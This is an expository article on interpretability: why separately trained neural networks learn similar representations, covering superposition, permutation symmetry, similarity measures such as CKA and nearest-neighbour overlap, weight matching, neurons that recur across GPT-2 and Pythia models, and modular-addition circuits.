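# Why separately trained neural networks learn similar representations of objects, and what this means for interpretability

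## What it means for two networks to have the same representation

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic, arranged in layers, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "cat". Training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic (the weights) until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The weights start at random values, so two networks with the same design and the same training photographs end up with different weights. Their inner workings may still be alike. For example, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Zoom In* that image networks of several designs contain parts that respond to curved lines.

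How similar separately trained networks are matters most to people who work on interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from what happens inside it. Explaining even one network takes a great deal of work, and researchers can reuse much of that work on another network only if the two have similar internals. To measure the similarity, they first have to define what counts as the same representation, and reasonable definitions give different results in practice.

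### Units, features and directions

Given a photograph of a mug, each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called the layer's *representation* of the mug. A layer might produce (0.2, 3.1, 0.0) for the mug and (0.3, 2.8, 0.1) for a teacup. Each number is the activation of one *unit*, or neuron. To compare two networks, researchers show both the same inputs and stack each network's lists into a table, with one row per input and one column per unit. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, use "representation" for the whole table. Below, X is the table for network A and Y is the table for network B.

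A *feature* is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as having a handle, being furry, or being made of glass. Sometimes a single unit encodes the feature, but more often the feature corresponds to a *direction*, meaning a weighted sum of units. Suppose a two-unit layer encodes furriness as 0.6 times unit 1 plus 0.8 times unit 2. A dog with activations (3, 4) scores 5 on that sum, and a car with activations (4, −3) scores 0. Using unit 1 alone would rank the car as furrier than the dog. When a photograph contains several things, their directions add together, so a dog on a sofa is represented by some amount of the dog direction plus some amount of the sofa direction.

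Features are hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe that "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two, and they try three definitions without committing to any. Under the one they had in mind while writing, a property is a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it. That definition is awkward here because it requires features to recur across networks, which makes "networks share features" partly true by definition. The looser definition, any property that a network encodes, leaves open whether networks share features.

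### More features than units

A layer has a limited number of units to represent the world's many properties. It can store more features than it has units by having several features share each unit, which is called *superposition*. In the smallest case, two features share one unit. Suppose the unit reads +1 when a photograph shows a cat, −1 when it shows a car, and 0 when it shows neither. A later layer can recover "cat" from the positive part and "car" from the negative part. This fails only when both are present, because +1 and −1 cancel and the unit reads 0, as if the photograph showed neither. If cats and cars each appear in one photograph in a hundred, independently, both appear in one in ten thousand. The example comes from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also shows that recovering the features this way requires a nonlinear readout. The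 best linear readout explains only half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are.

Two units can represent three features, such as apple, cat and car, as arrows 120 degrees apart. If only an apple is present, the reading is 1 along the apple direction and −½ along each of the other two. A later step that sets negative values to zero removes these false readings. If all three features are present in equal amounts, the arrows sum to zero.

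Superposition is one reason single units can be hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called *polysemantic*.

The main tool for pulling such mixtures apart is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each representation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A photograph of a breakfast table might come out as 0.9 of a "mug" entry plus 0.5 of "wooden surface" plus 0.2 of "steam", with every other entry at zero. In symbols, the autoencoder takes a representation h and computes

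$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c,$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, the columns of D are the dictionary directions, and z gives the amount of each. Training chooses U, b, D and c to make the following quantity small:

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes using many entries at once, which is reasonable if each input contains only a few of the things in the world. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list entries from autoencoders on text that include "rabbit", "cats or cat-related topics" and "Byzantine Empire".

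To be cautious, researchers call the dictionary entries *latents* rather than features. Whoever trains the autoencoder chooses the size of the dictionary beforehand. Shi and colleagues report a warning from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, that finding 30 million latents would not show that there are 30 million features.

### Why unit 17 here is not unit 17 there

The simplest way to compare two networks would be position by position. It fails, and a network with two hidden units is enough to show why. Let the input be two measurements of a photograph: w, the amount of wheel, and f, the amount of fur. The hidden units compute

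$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2w - f), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3f - w),$$

and the output, a score for "vehicle", is 5h₁ − 4h₂. A photograph with w = 3 and f = 2 gives h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 3, so the score is 20 − 12 = 8.

Swapping the two hidden units changes the hidden representation without changing the function the network computes. If we swap their incoming weights, the hidden layer changes from (4, 3) to (3, 4). If we also swap their outgoing weights, the output becomes −4 times the first unit plus 5 times the second. The score is still −12 + 20 = 8, and the scores for all other photographs also stay the same. If we had swapped only the incoming weights, the score would have been 15 − 16 = −1.

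The same holds at any width. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) write the reordering as a *permutation* matrix P, and credit the observation to Hecht-Nielsen (1990). The reordering changes the layer's incoming weights W to PW, its biases b to Pb, and the next layer's weights V to VPᵀ, where Pᵀ undoes the reordering. The network's output stays the same because the activation function acts on each unit separately, so reordering the units before or after applying it gives the same result.

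A layer of 512 units has 512! (512 × 511 × … × 1) possible orderings, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶. For three such layers, Ainsworth and colleagues put the count at 10³⁴⁹⁸, compared with an upper estimate of 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. Only the random initialization and other chance events in training determine which ordering a network ends up with, so there is no reason to expect the 17th unit of one network to be related to the 17th unit of another.

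### A ladder of sameness

Any sensible comparison of two networks' representations must ignore the order of their neurons. Researchers disagree about which other differences it should ignore, and with each one it does, less of what an interpreter learns about one network can be applied to the other.

Under the strictest standard, two networks have the same representation only if their units are identical up to reordering, so that Y = XP, where P is a permutation matrix. Someone who has labelled the units of network A can then reuse the labels on network B, given a list of matching units. If unit 17 in A responds to handles and its match in B is unit 403, then unit 403 responds to handles. An account of how A's units combine, such as a wheel unit and a window unit exciting a car unit, also provides a hypothesis about B that can be checked against B's weights.

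Under a looser standard, two representations also count as the same if they differ by a *rotation*, a change of axes that preserves all distances (reflections count too), so that Y = XQ, with QQᵀ equal to the identity matrix. Suppose unit 1 in a layer responds to cats and unit 2 to cars. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both cats and cars. The cat and car directions are still at right angles, and turning the axes back restores the original, so no information is lost. A polysemantic unit therefore does not prove superposition, because one can occur even when a layer has as many units as features. Under this standard, an interpreter can transfer labels on directions to the other network, but not labels on single units. To do this, the interpreter runs the same inputs through both networks, estimates Q by finding the rotation that minimizes ‖XQ − Y‖ (the orthogonal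 Procrustes problem), and applies it to each labelled direction. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so relations such as "the dog lies nearer to the cat than to the car" also carry over.

A still looser definition treats two representations as the same if they are related by any *invertible linear map*, Y = XA. The matrix A may stretch one direction a hundredfold and shrink another, as long as it collapses none to zero. The argument for this definition is that the next layer can absorb A⁻¹ into its weights, so the network's output need not change. Linear readouts carry over. If a weighted sum with weights v measures furriness in the first network's activations X, then weights A⁻¹v measure it in the second network's activations Y, because YA⁻¹v = XA · A⁻¹v = Xv. Statements about which features are large or which objects lie close together do not carry over.

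Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that a similarity measure should not ignore all differences that an invertible linear map can remove. If it does, and a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, the measure gives the same score to all representations of full rank. For example, if two networks with 4,096 units each are shown a thousand photographs, an exact linear map between their representations will almost always exist, whether or not the networks have anything in common. A linear map therefore counts as evidence only if it also works on inputs that weren't used to fit it. They also argue that training is sensitive to stretching, and that separately trained networks tend to agree on which directions are large, so a measure should preserve this information.

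The right standard depends partly on which part of the network is being compared. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) show this for the transformer, the design behind current language models, in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. A transformer's feed-forward layers apply an activation function to each unit separately, and with the common function GELU, only reordering the units preserves the computation. In the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, any rotation preserves the computation once the normalisation steps are in a suitable form. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect separately trained networks to have matching units there. Inside an attention head, the part that moves information between words, any invertible map preserves the computation.

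The last standard ignores coordinates and depends only on which inputs are neighbours. Two networks meet it if each input has the same nearest neighbours in both, for example the teacup and the bowl for the mug. An interpreter can carry over statements about objects, such as which ones a network groups together, but no unit, direction or readout. Reordering is a special case of rotation, and rotation is a special case of an invertible linear map. The neighbour standard is looser than the rotation standard, because rotation preserves neighbours, but it is neither looser nor stricter than the linear one. A linear map that stretches one axis can change neighbours, and two networks can have identical neighbours with no linear map between them.

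Equal behaviour does not guarantee that two networks meet any of these standards because, as Klabunde and colleagues stress, networks can give the same answers from dissimilar representations. Similar representations are also weak evidence of equal behaviour, since a similarity measure may ignore a difference that affects the output.

### Three ways to put a number on it

*One-to-one matching* tests the strictest standard. It pairs every unit of A with a different unit of B so that the total similarity is as high as possible. With correlation as the similarity, and D units in each network, the score is

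$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} \mathrm{corr}\big(X_{j},\, Y_{\pi(j)}\big),$$

where X_j is the column of activations of unit j and π runs over all orderings. Picking the best partner for each unit in turn does not solve the problem. Say A's first unit correlates 0.9 and 0.8 with B's two units, and A's second unit correlates 0.8 and 0.1. Taking the 0.9 first leaves a 0.1, for a total of 1.0, while the other pairing gives 1.6. The Hungarian algorithm, the usual choice, finds the best pairing without trying all the orderings. One-to-one matching has a blind spot, which Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, illustrate with faces. If one network spends six units on faces and the other spends five, one of the six must pair with something almost unrelated, even if the two networks encode the same information about faces.

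*Neighbour overlap* (mKNN) tests the loosest standard. For each input i out of n, let S_i be the set of its k nearest neighbours in A, and T_i the set of its k nearest in B. Count the inputs that are in both sets, add up the counts, and divide by the largest total possible, which is n times k:

$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{|S_1 \cap T_1| + |S_2 \cap T_2| + \dots + |S_n \cap T_n|}{n \times k}.$$

The formula uses only the identity of the neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the distances to those neighbours can differ between the networks.

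Five objects and three tiny networks, each with a single unit, make this concrete. The activations are invented, and k is 2.

| Object | A | B | C | Two nearest in A and in C | Two nearest in B | Shared by A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | dog, apple | dog, apple | 2 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | cat, apple | cat, apple | 2 |
| apple | 4 | 6 | 2 | dog, cat | car, lorry | 0 |
| car | 9 | 9 | 10 | lorry, apple | lorry, apple | 2 |
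| lorry | 10 | 10 | 18 | car, apple | car, apple | 2 |

The overlap between A and B is (2 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 2) / (5 × 2) = 0.8, and the overlap between A and C is 1. The 0.8 is less impressive than it looks because each object has only four possible neighbours, so choosing two at random for each network would give an overlap of 0.5 on average. With a thousand objects and k = 10, chance would give about 0.01.

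*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) asks for more than shared neighbours. Subtract from each column its average, so that every unit has mean zero. Then take, within each network, the dot product between every pair of inputs, which gives a table of how similar the network makes each object to each other object. CKA compares the two tables entry by entry and divides by their sizes:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\langle XX^{\top},\, YY^{\top}\rangle}{\|XX^{\top}\|\,\|YY^{\top}\|} = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|}.$$

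Here the angle brackets multiply matching entries and add them up, and the double bars take the square root of the sum of squared entries. Kornblith and colleagues use this linear version of CKA for most of their experiments. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating the activations doesn't change it, because XQ(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Multiplying all activations by the same positive number doesn't change it either. CKA therefore cannot distinguish two networks with matching units from two networks that are rotated copies of each other.

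With one unit per network, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns. For the five objects, it is 0.96 between A and B and 0.86 between A and C. B is therefore the closer match to A by CKA, but C is closer by neighbour overlap. In C, the gap between car and lorry has grown from 1 to 8, which distorts the distances but doesn't change any object's neighbours. In B, only the apple has moved, by two steps, but it has lost both of its neighbours.

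### The claim, in three strengths

In 2015, before most of these measures existed, Li and colleagues called it "convergent learning" when separately trained networks learn features that are individually similar, or groups of features that span similar low-dimensional spaces. In 2020 Olah and colleagues generalised this into a claim of *universality*, that analogous features and connections form across models and tasks. They called the claim speculative and their evidence for it anecdotal.

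The weak form of the claim is that separately trained networks agree, well beyond chance, on which inputs are similar. Neighbour overlap is enough to test this. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 conjecture, makes the much stronger claim that networks converge on one shared model of reality as they grow. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence for it nevertheless comes from neighbour overlap.

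In the middle form of the claim, networks share many of their features, either as directions or as small groups of units that together represent the same things. A rotation or linear map fitted on some inputs can then match features in one network to those in another, and it still works on new inputs. Each network may also have some features that the other lacks. Olah and colleagues allowed for this outcome when they described "in between worlds", where some lessons transfer between models and others do not.

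Under the strong form, a given part of the world has a limited set of features, and each network learns some of them and stores them in its own order. Convergence would then mean that features match one to one across networks, and interpretability researchers could compile what Olah and colleagues imagined as a "periodic table of visual features". Mismatched units alone do not refute this form, since rotation and superposition can both scramble the units while the underlying features stay the same. In layers where that happens, researchers should compare the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead, but this test is only as good as the assumption that each latent corresponds to one feature.

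## Matching neurons between separately trained networks

Taken literally, the strong form of the claim predicts that two networks trained on the same data differ only in the order of their units. One way to test this is to record what each unit responds to and look for a unit in the other network that responds to the same things. Another is to reorder one network's units to match the other's, average the two networks' weights, and check whether the resulting network still works. Researchers tried both methods on image networks first, and their later results on language models fit the literal claim less well.

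### Four copies of AlexNet

In 2015, Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers from different random starting weights on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All four had nearly the same design as AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

Each unit in a convolutional layer is a small filter that the network applies at every position in the image. Li and colleagues recorded each unit's activations across the ImageNet validation photographs and correlated every unit in a layer of the first network with every unit in the same layer of the second. They paired the units one to one, and also matched each unit with the unit it correlated with most, even if several units shared the same partner. For most units, the two methods chose the same partner.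 The table shows how many units had a partner with a correlation above 0.5.

| Convolutional layer | Units | Share with a partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 83% |
| 2 | 256 | 63% |
| 3 | 384 | 37% |
| 4 | 384 | 8% |
| 5 | 256 | 25% |

The literal claim nearly holds in the first layer, which mostly detects blobs of colour and edges at particular angles. By the fourth layer, it fails for more than 90% of units.

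A unit with no one-to-one match in the other network may still correspond to a group of units there. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units was enough for a reasonable prediction, and in the second layer 2.5 units did almost as well as all 256. When they clustered the second layer, they found four units in one network and three in the other that all responded to green objects. One-to-one matching misses uneven splits like this.

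From the third layer on, even groups of neurons predicted the other network's neurons poorly. The error never fell below 0.38, compared with roughly 0.5 when the penalty was heavy enough to remove most of the map. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the deeper features differed or their fitting procedure had failed to find the right map.

### Averaging two networks

The two-unit vehicle network from the previous section shows why averaging tests the claim. Network A is the original, and network B is the same network with its hidden units swapped. Both give the photograph with w = 3 and f = 2 a score of 8. If we average their weights without undoing the swap, we blend the wheel unit with the fur unit. Each hidden unit becomes ReLU(0.5w + f) with an outgoing weight of 0.5, so the score drops to 3.5, and extra fur now raises the vehicle score. If we swap B's units back first, the average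 is identical to A and the score remains 8.

Real networks are never exact copies, so Ainsworth and colleagues measured how much worse the blends between them are. Write Θ_A for all the weights of A and π(Θ_B) for the weights of B after reordering. L is the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The *loss barrier* is

$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} L\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_A + \lambda\,\pi(\Theta_B)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\Theta_A) + L(\Theta_B)\big).$$

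The loss barrier between two networks is the highest loss on the straight line between their weights, minus the average loss of the two endpoints. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most networks produced by ordinary training have no barrier between them once their units are in the right order.

Ainsworth and colleagues' main method for finding that order, *weight matching*, works as follows:

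1. Keep A fixed, and start with B's units in their own order.
2. Pick a hidden layer ℓ. For every unit in A and every unit in B, score how well their weights agree: take the dot product of their incoming weights and add the dot product of their outgoing weights. With W for the weight matrices and P for the current reorderings of B's other layers, the table of scores is

$$S = W^{A}_{\ell}\, P_{\ell-1}\, (W^{B}_{\ell})^{\top} + (W^{A}_{\ell+1})^{\top} P_{\ell+1}\, W^{B}_{\ell+1}.$$

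3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorder B's layer to fit it.
4. Go on to another layer. Reordering one layer changes the scores in its neighbours, so keep going through all the layers until nothing changes.

Every change raises the total agreement and the number of orderings is finite, so the procedure must stop, though it may not stop at the best ordering. Finding the best ordering is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, so no known efficient method always succeeds. The procedure needs no data and takes about three seconds on a network with three hidden layers of 512 units. On ImageNet, a single pass through the layers led to an averaged network with about 7% accuracy, while repeating the passes until nothing changed, as in step 4, led to one with 51%.

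Matching removed the barrier between two simple networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Ainsworth and colleagues trained two convolutional designs, VGG-16 and ResNet20, at different widths (numbers of units per layer). At standard width, a barrier remained after matching, but it shrank as the networks got wider and reached zero between large ResNets. On ImageNet, matching two ResNet50 networks lowered the barrier by 67%, and Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that wider networks would have done better.

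Networks can be matched even when they were trained on different mixes of data. In another experiment, one network was trained mostly on half of the classes in CIFAR-100 and the other mostly on the remaining half. After weight matching, averaging their weights produced a network with a lower test loss on the combined data than either original, though not a higher accuracy.

A plausible reason for the effect of width is that a wide layer has room for almost every useful feature, while a narrow one must leave some out or mix them. More generally, Ainsworth and colleagues hypothesize that linear maps relate the layers of separately trained networks, and that these maps must be permutations only in the limit of infinite width.

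A zero barrier is also weaker evidence than a match between individual units. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025), cited by Theus and colleagues, found that weight matching lines up the directions that each layer amplifies most. Two networks could agree on those directions and average well even if many of their units differed. This may partly explain why wide ResNets can be easy to average even though most deep units in the AlexNet copies had no partner, but the ResNets and AlexNets also differed in design and training data.

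For some pairs of good solutions, no reordering of units removes the barrier between them. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed such a pair by hand, giving each network two hidden layers of two units. Both networks label a point (x₁, x₂) as positive if x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Network A uses its first hidden layer to check x₂ and its second to check x₁, and network B does the reverse. When both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, the networks compute the same function, −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂). B's units can be ordered in four ways, and a barrier remains in each case. With the units in their original order, the input-dependent weights cancel, and the network halfway between A and B outputs −1 for every point. The two networks use the same features at different depths, but a permutation only moves units within a layer.

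Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that ordinary training must favour solutions that line up, though they could not say how. Their method failed on networks early in training, on VGG networks trained on MNIST, and on some networks trained with a badly chosen learning rate. These failures don't refute the conjecture, because a better ordering of the neurons might exist among the vast number the method never tried.

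### The units that do recur

The tests described so far compared networks of the same design. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman, Efros and Shocher looked for shared units in eight image models that differed in design and task, five that analyse photographs and three that generate them. They used a generator to produce 1,600 images, showed these to the analysing models, and correlated the activations of units from all layers. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the five most correlated with the other, and then grouped units that had the same role.

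About 50 concepts typically remained for each dataset. For photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, they included the fish itself, the head, hand and shirt of the person holding it, and general properties such as contours and shading. The researchers also used matched units to edit pictures. They removed the beer from a glass by lowering the target activation of one matched unit and searching for a picture that fitted the new target. However, correlation can be misleading. One matched pair of units responded where a dog's tongue would normally be, although the tongue wasn't visible. Fifty concepts is also few for models with thousands of units, and this count doesn't measure the share of units that recur.

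Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured that share for language in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They used five copies of GPT-2, a language model design from 2019, that differed only in their random seed. They ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through each copy and, for every feed-forward neuron, found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four copies. Some of the tens of thousands of candidates will correlate by luck, so they subtracted a baseline, the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. If single neurons had no special status, the mixtures would correlate just as well.

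In GPT2-medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, about 1.3%, beat the baseline by more than 0.5. In GPT2-small, the share was 4.16%. The neurons that recurred were unusually easy to interpret. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, others responded to medical text or to places in Canada, and 18 of the 26 letters had at least one dedicated neuron. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which follows five GPT-2 models through training, reports that recurring neurons appear early, that more than 80% of them still recur at later checkpoints, and that disabling them significantly raises the loss.

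The lower share in the larger model could mean that agreement declines with size, or it could result from the subtraction alone. Shi and colleagues point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the subtraction could produce the decline if the best correlation with random mixtures grows faster with model size than the best correlation with real neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) did not use that subtraction in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart, however weak the correlation. The table gives their counts for pairs of training runs of Pythia, an open family of language models.

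| Parameters | Neurons per model | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The baseline therefore only partly explains the decline in the share of neurons that match. The number of matches grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.68, so doubling the neurons multiplies the matches by about 1.6 and lowers the share by about a fifth. Dravid and colleagues found similar exponents, between 0.5 and 0.7, between different families of language models with up to about 30 billion parameters, and again in image models with up to 5 billion.

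They attribute the pattern to superposition. Suppose one unit in each network gets 90% of its variance from "cat" and the rest from unrelated features, which differ between the networks. The two units then have a correlation of 0.9. If "cat" supplies only 20% of the variance, the correlation is 0.2, even if each network as a whole encodes cats well. A feature therefore produces a matching pair of units only if it accounts for most of one unit's variance in each network.

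To get from there to a growth rate, Dravid and colleagues rank the features by importance and assume that feature r is worth an amount w_r proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Let s_r be the ratio of signal to interference in the unit that isolates feature r best. A network with N neurons then divides a limited budget of isolation among its features:

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

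where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a muddled feature helps more than polishing a clean one. At the optimum, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any, so w_r / (1 + s_r) is constant among them. This gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0,$$

and zero for all less important features. Adding up the budget shows that the cutoff r₀ grows as N^(1/β), and the number of features clean enough to match grows at the same rate. The measured exponent of 0.68 corresponds to a β of about 1.5.

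This model assumes that the networks share one ranked list of features, so it cannot be evidence that they do. It correctly predicts that recurring neurons become more selective as networks grow, while the others continue to respond to a mix of features. In one case, Dravid and colleagues used a single recurring neuron from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages. It scored 0.98 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. A neuron that also responded to JavaScript but did not recur scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection.

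### Transformers need rotations as well

A transformer's residual stream can be rotated without changing what the network computes, so Theus and colleagues extended weight matching to include rotations as well as reorderings. They fitted one rotation for the whole residual stream, a permutation for each feed-forward layer, and a pairing of the attention heads. In a second method, *learned matching*, they started from this alignment and adjusted it by gradient descent to lower the loss of networks about halfway between the two. To test whether rotation mattered, they also ran learned matching while permuting the residual stream instead of rotating it.

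| Alignment | Barrier, image transformers on CIFAR-10 | Barrier, small GPT-2 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Learned, permutations only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Weight matching with a rotation | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with a rotation | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Reordering removes much of the barrier, but removing the rest for the image transformers took a well-chosen rotation. Learned matching improved on weight matching mainly by refining the rotation. It left the permutations of the feed-forward neurons essentially unchanged, so weight matching had already matched those neurons about as well as learned matching could.

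The learned alignment is chosen to make the averaged network perform well, so its zero barrier is weaker evidence for shared features than a zero barrier from weight matching, which doesn't use the data. But the learned alignment cannot repair a bad average by retraining the networks, because the permitted transformations leave each network's function unchanged. The models were small, with six layers each, and a barrier remained between the language models.

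Newer designs have further symmetries to undo. In mixture-of-experts models, for example, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and the order of the experts is arbitrary. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to these models and uses it to find straight paths between the weights of separately trained models along which loss stays low.

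### Why single units are often the wrong thing to match

The literal claim that separately trained networks learn the same neurons in a different order holds best for wide image networks trained on small datasets. Reordering the neurons in one such network can align it with another well enough to average their weights without hurting performance. The claim also holds for most first-layer units in the AlexNet copies. In language models, it holds only for a minority of feed-forward neurons, and that minority shrinks as the models grow. It is the wrong claim to test for the residual stream.

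Even neurons that match may differ in some of what they respond to. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that responded to the marker at the beginning of a text, and many near-duplicates that responded to the same word. They suggest that such duplicates may respond to the same common feature but also to different rare ones. If so, a high correlation between two neurons doesn't guarantee that a label for one fully describes the other. They conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does.

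Looking for neurons that recur across separately trained networks is still an easy way to find ones worth interpreting, because it requires no labels and these neurons tend to have a clear meaning. But labels for these neurons cover only a small part of a large language model. To transfer labels for the rest to another network, researchers have to match directions instead of individual neurons, either by fitting a rotation between whole layers or by comparing the latents of sparse autoencoders.

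## Networks that compute the same function: modular arithmetic and evolved pictures

Li and colleagues could not explain why the deeper units of their AlexNets failed to match. Very small networks avoid this problem because a person can work out nearly everything they compute. The best-studied ones do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around a circle.

### Adding with sines and cosines

On a twelve-hour clock, 10 o'clock plus 5 hours is 3 o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, which means adding the numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113. Each network received two numbers from 0 to 112 and scored each of the 113 possible answers. The numbers were entered as arbitrary symbols, so the input did not indicate that 8 is close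 to 9.

The main network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 feed-forward neurons, and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues traced the trained network's arithmetic from input to output and found three steps:

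1. Look up where each number lies on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a lies at the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113, so its coordinates are cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a).
2. Combine the coordinates of a and b into the coordinates of their sum. With α for the angle of a and β for the angle of b, the identities are

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$
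$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta.$$

3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct, and add up the scores from all the circles.

One circle would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the correct answer scores 1, but 25 scores 0.998, because it is 8 more than 17 and a step of 8 goes almost exactly once around that circle. At frequency 35, 25 scores −0.990. With both circles, 17 has a total of 2 and 25 has a total of 0.008.

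The main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of cosines at these frequencies explained 95% of the variance in its scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss substantially, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

### A stock of 56 frequencies

Frequencies k and 113 − k give the same cosine, so there are only 56 different circles. Under the strong form of the claim, each network learns some features from a limited set, and here we know the whole set. A network that uses five frequencies could use any of 3,819,816 combinations. Two networks with five randomly chosen frequencies each would share 0.45 frequencies on average, and 61% of such pairs would share none.

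Nanda and colleagues published the frequencies of five networks that differed only in their random seed:

| Run | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Three of the ten pairs of networks share one frequency, and the other seven share none. Random sets of the same sizes would average 2.8 matches across the ten pairs, so the networks share frequencies about as often as expected by chance. In other experiments with the same modulus, networks trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) used two to five frequencies. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, used five to nine.

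No frequency suits the task better than another. If a + b = c modulo 113, then 3a + 3b = 3c, so multiplying every number by 3 maps the addition table onto itself and turns frequency 14 into frequency 42. Because 113 is prime, a suitable multiplier can turn any frequency into any other. The network receives the numbers only as arbitrary symbols, so its random starting weights and the random choice of training pairs must determine which frequencies it learns.

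Standard similarity measures would not detect what these networks have in common, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated across the 113 numbers. If all the circles are the same size, linear CKA between two networks' lookup tables is the number of shared frequencies divided by √(mn), where m and n are the number of frequencies each network uses. The main run and seed 3 would score 1/√20, or about 0.22. The main run and seed 1 would score 0, although both can add. A linear map from one of their tables to the other, fitted on some of the numbers, would also fail on the rest. Still, someone who has decoded one of these networks knows to look for circles in the next, and can find the frequencies directly with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves.

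### From clock faces to shuffled cards

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) tested whether the same pattern holds for other operations. It used seven *groups*, sets of operations that can be combined and undone. One group is the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network is given two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

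Mathematicians can write the elements of a group as matrices, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. For addition on a circle, the matrices are rotations. Each finite group has a fixed list of basic ways to do this, called irreducible representations, and the 56 frequencies are nearly the whole list for addition modulo 113. According to Chughtai and colleagues, their networks all used the same method, which was to look up the matrices for the two inputs, multiply them, and compare the product with each candidate answer.

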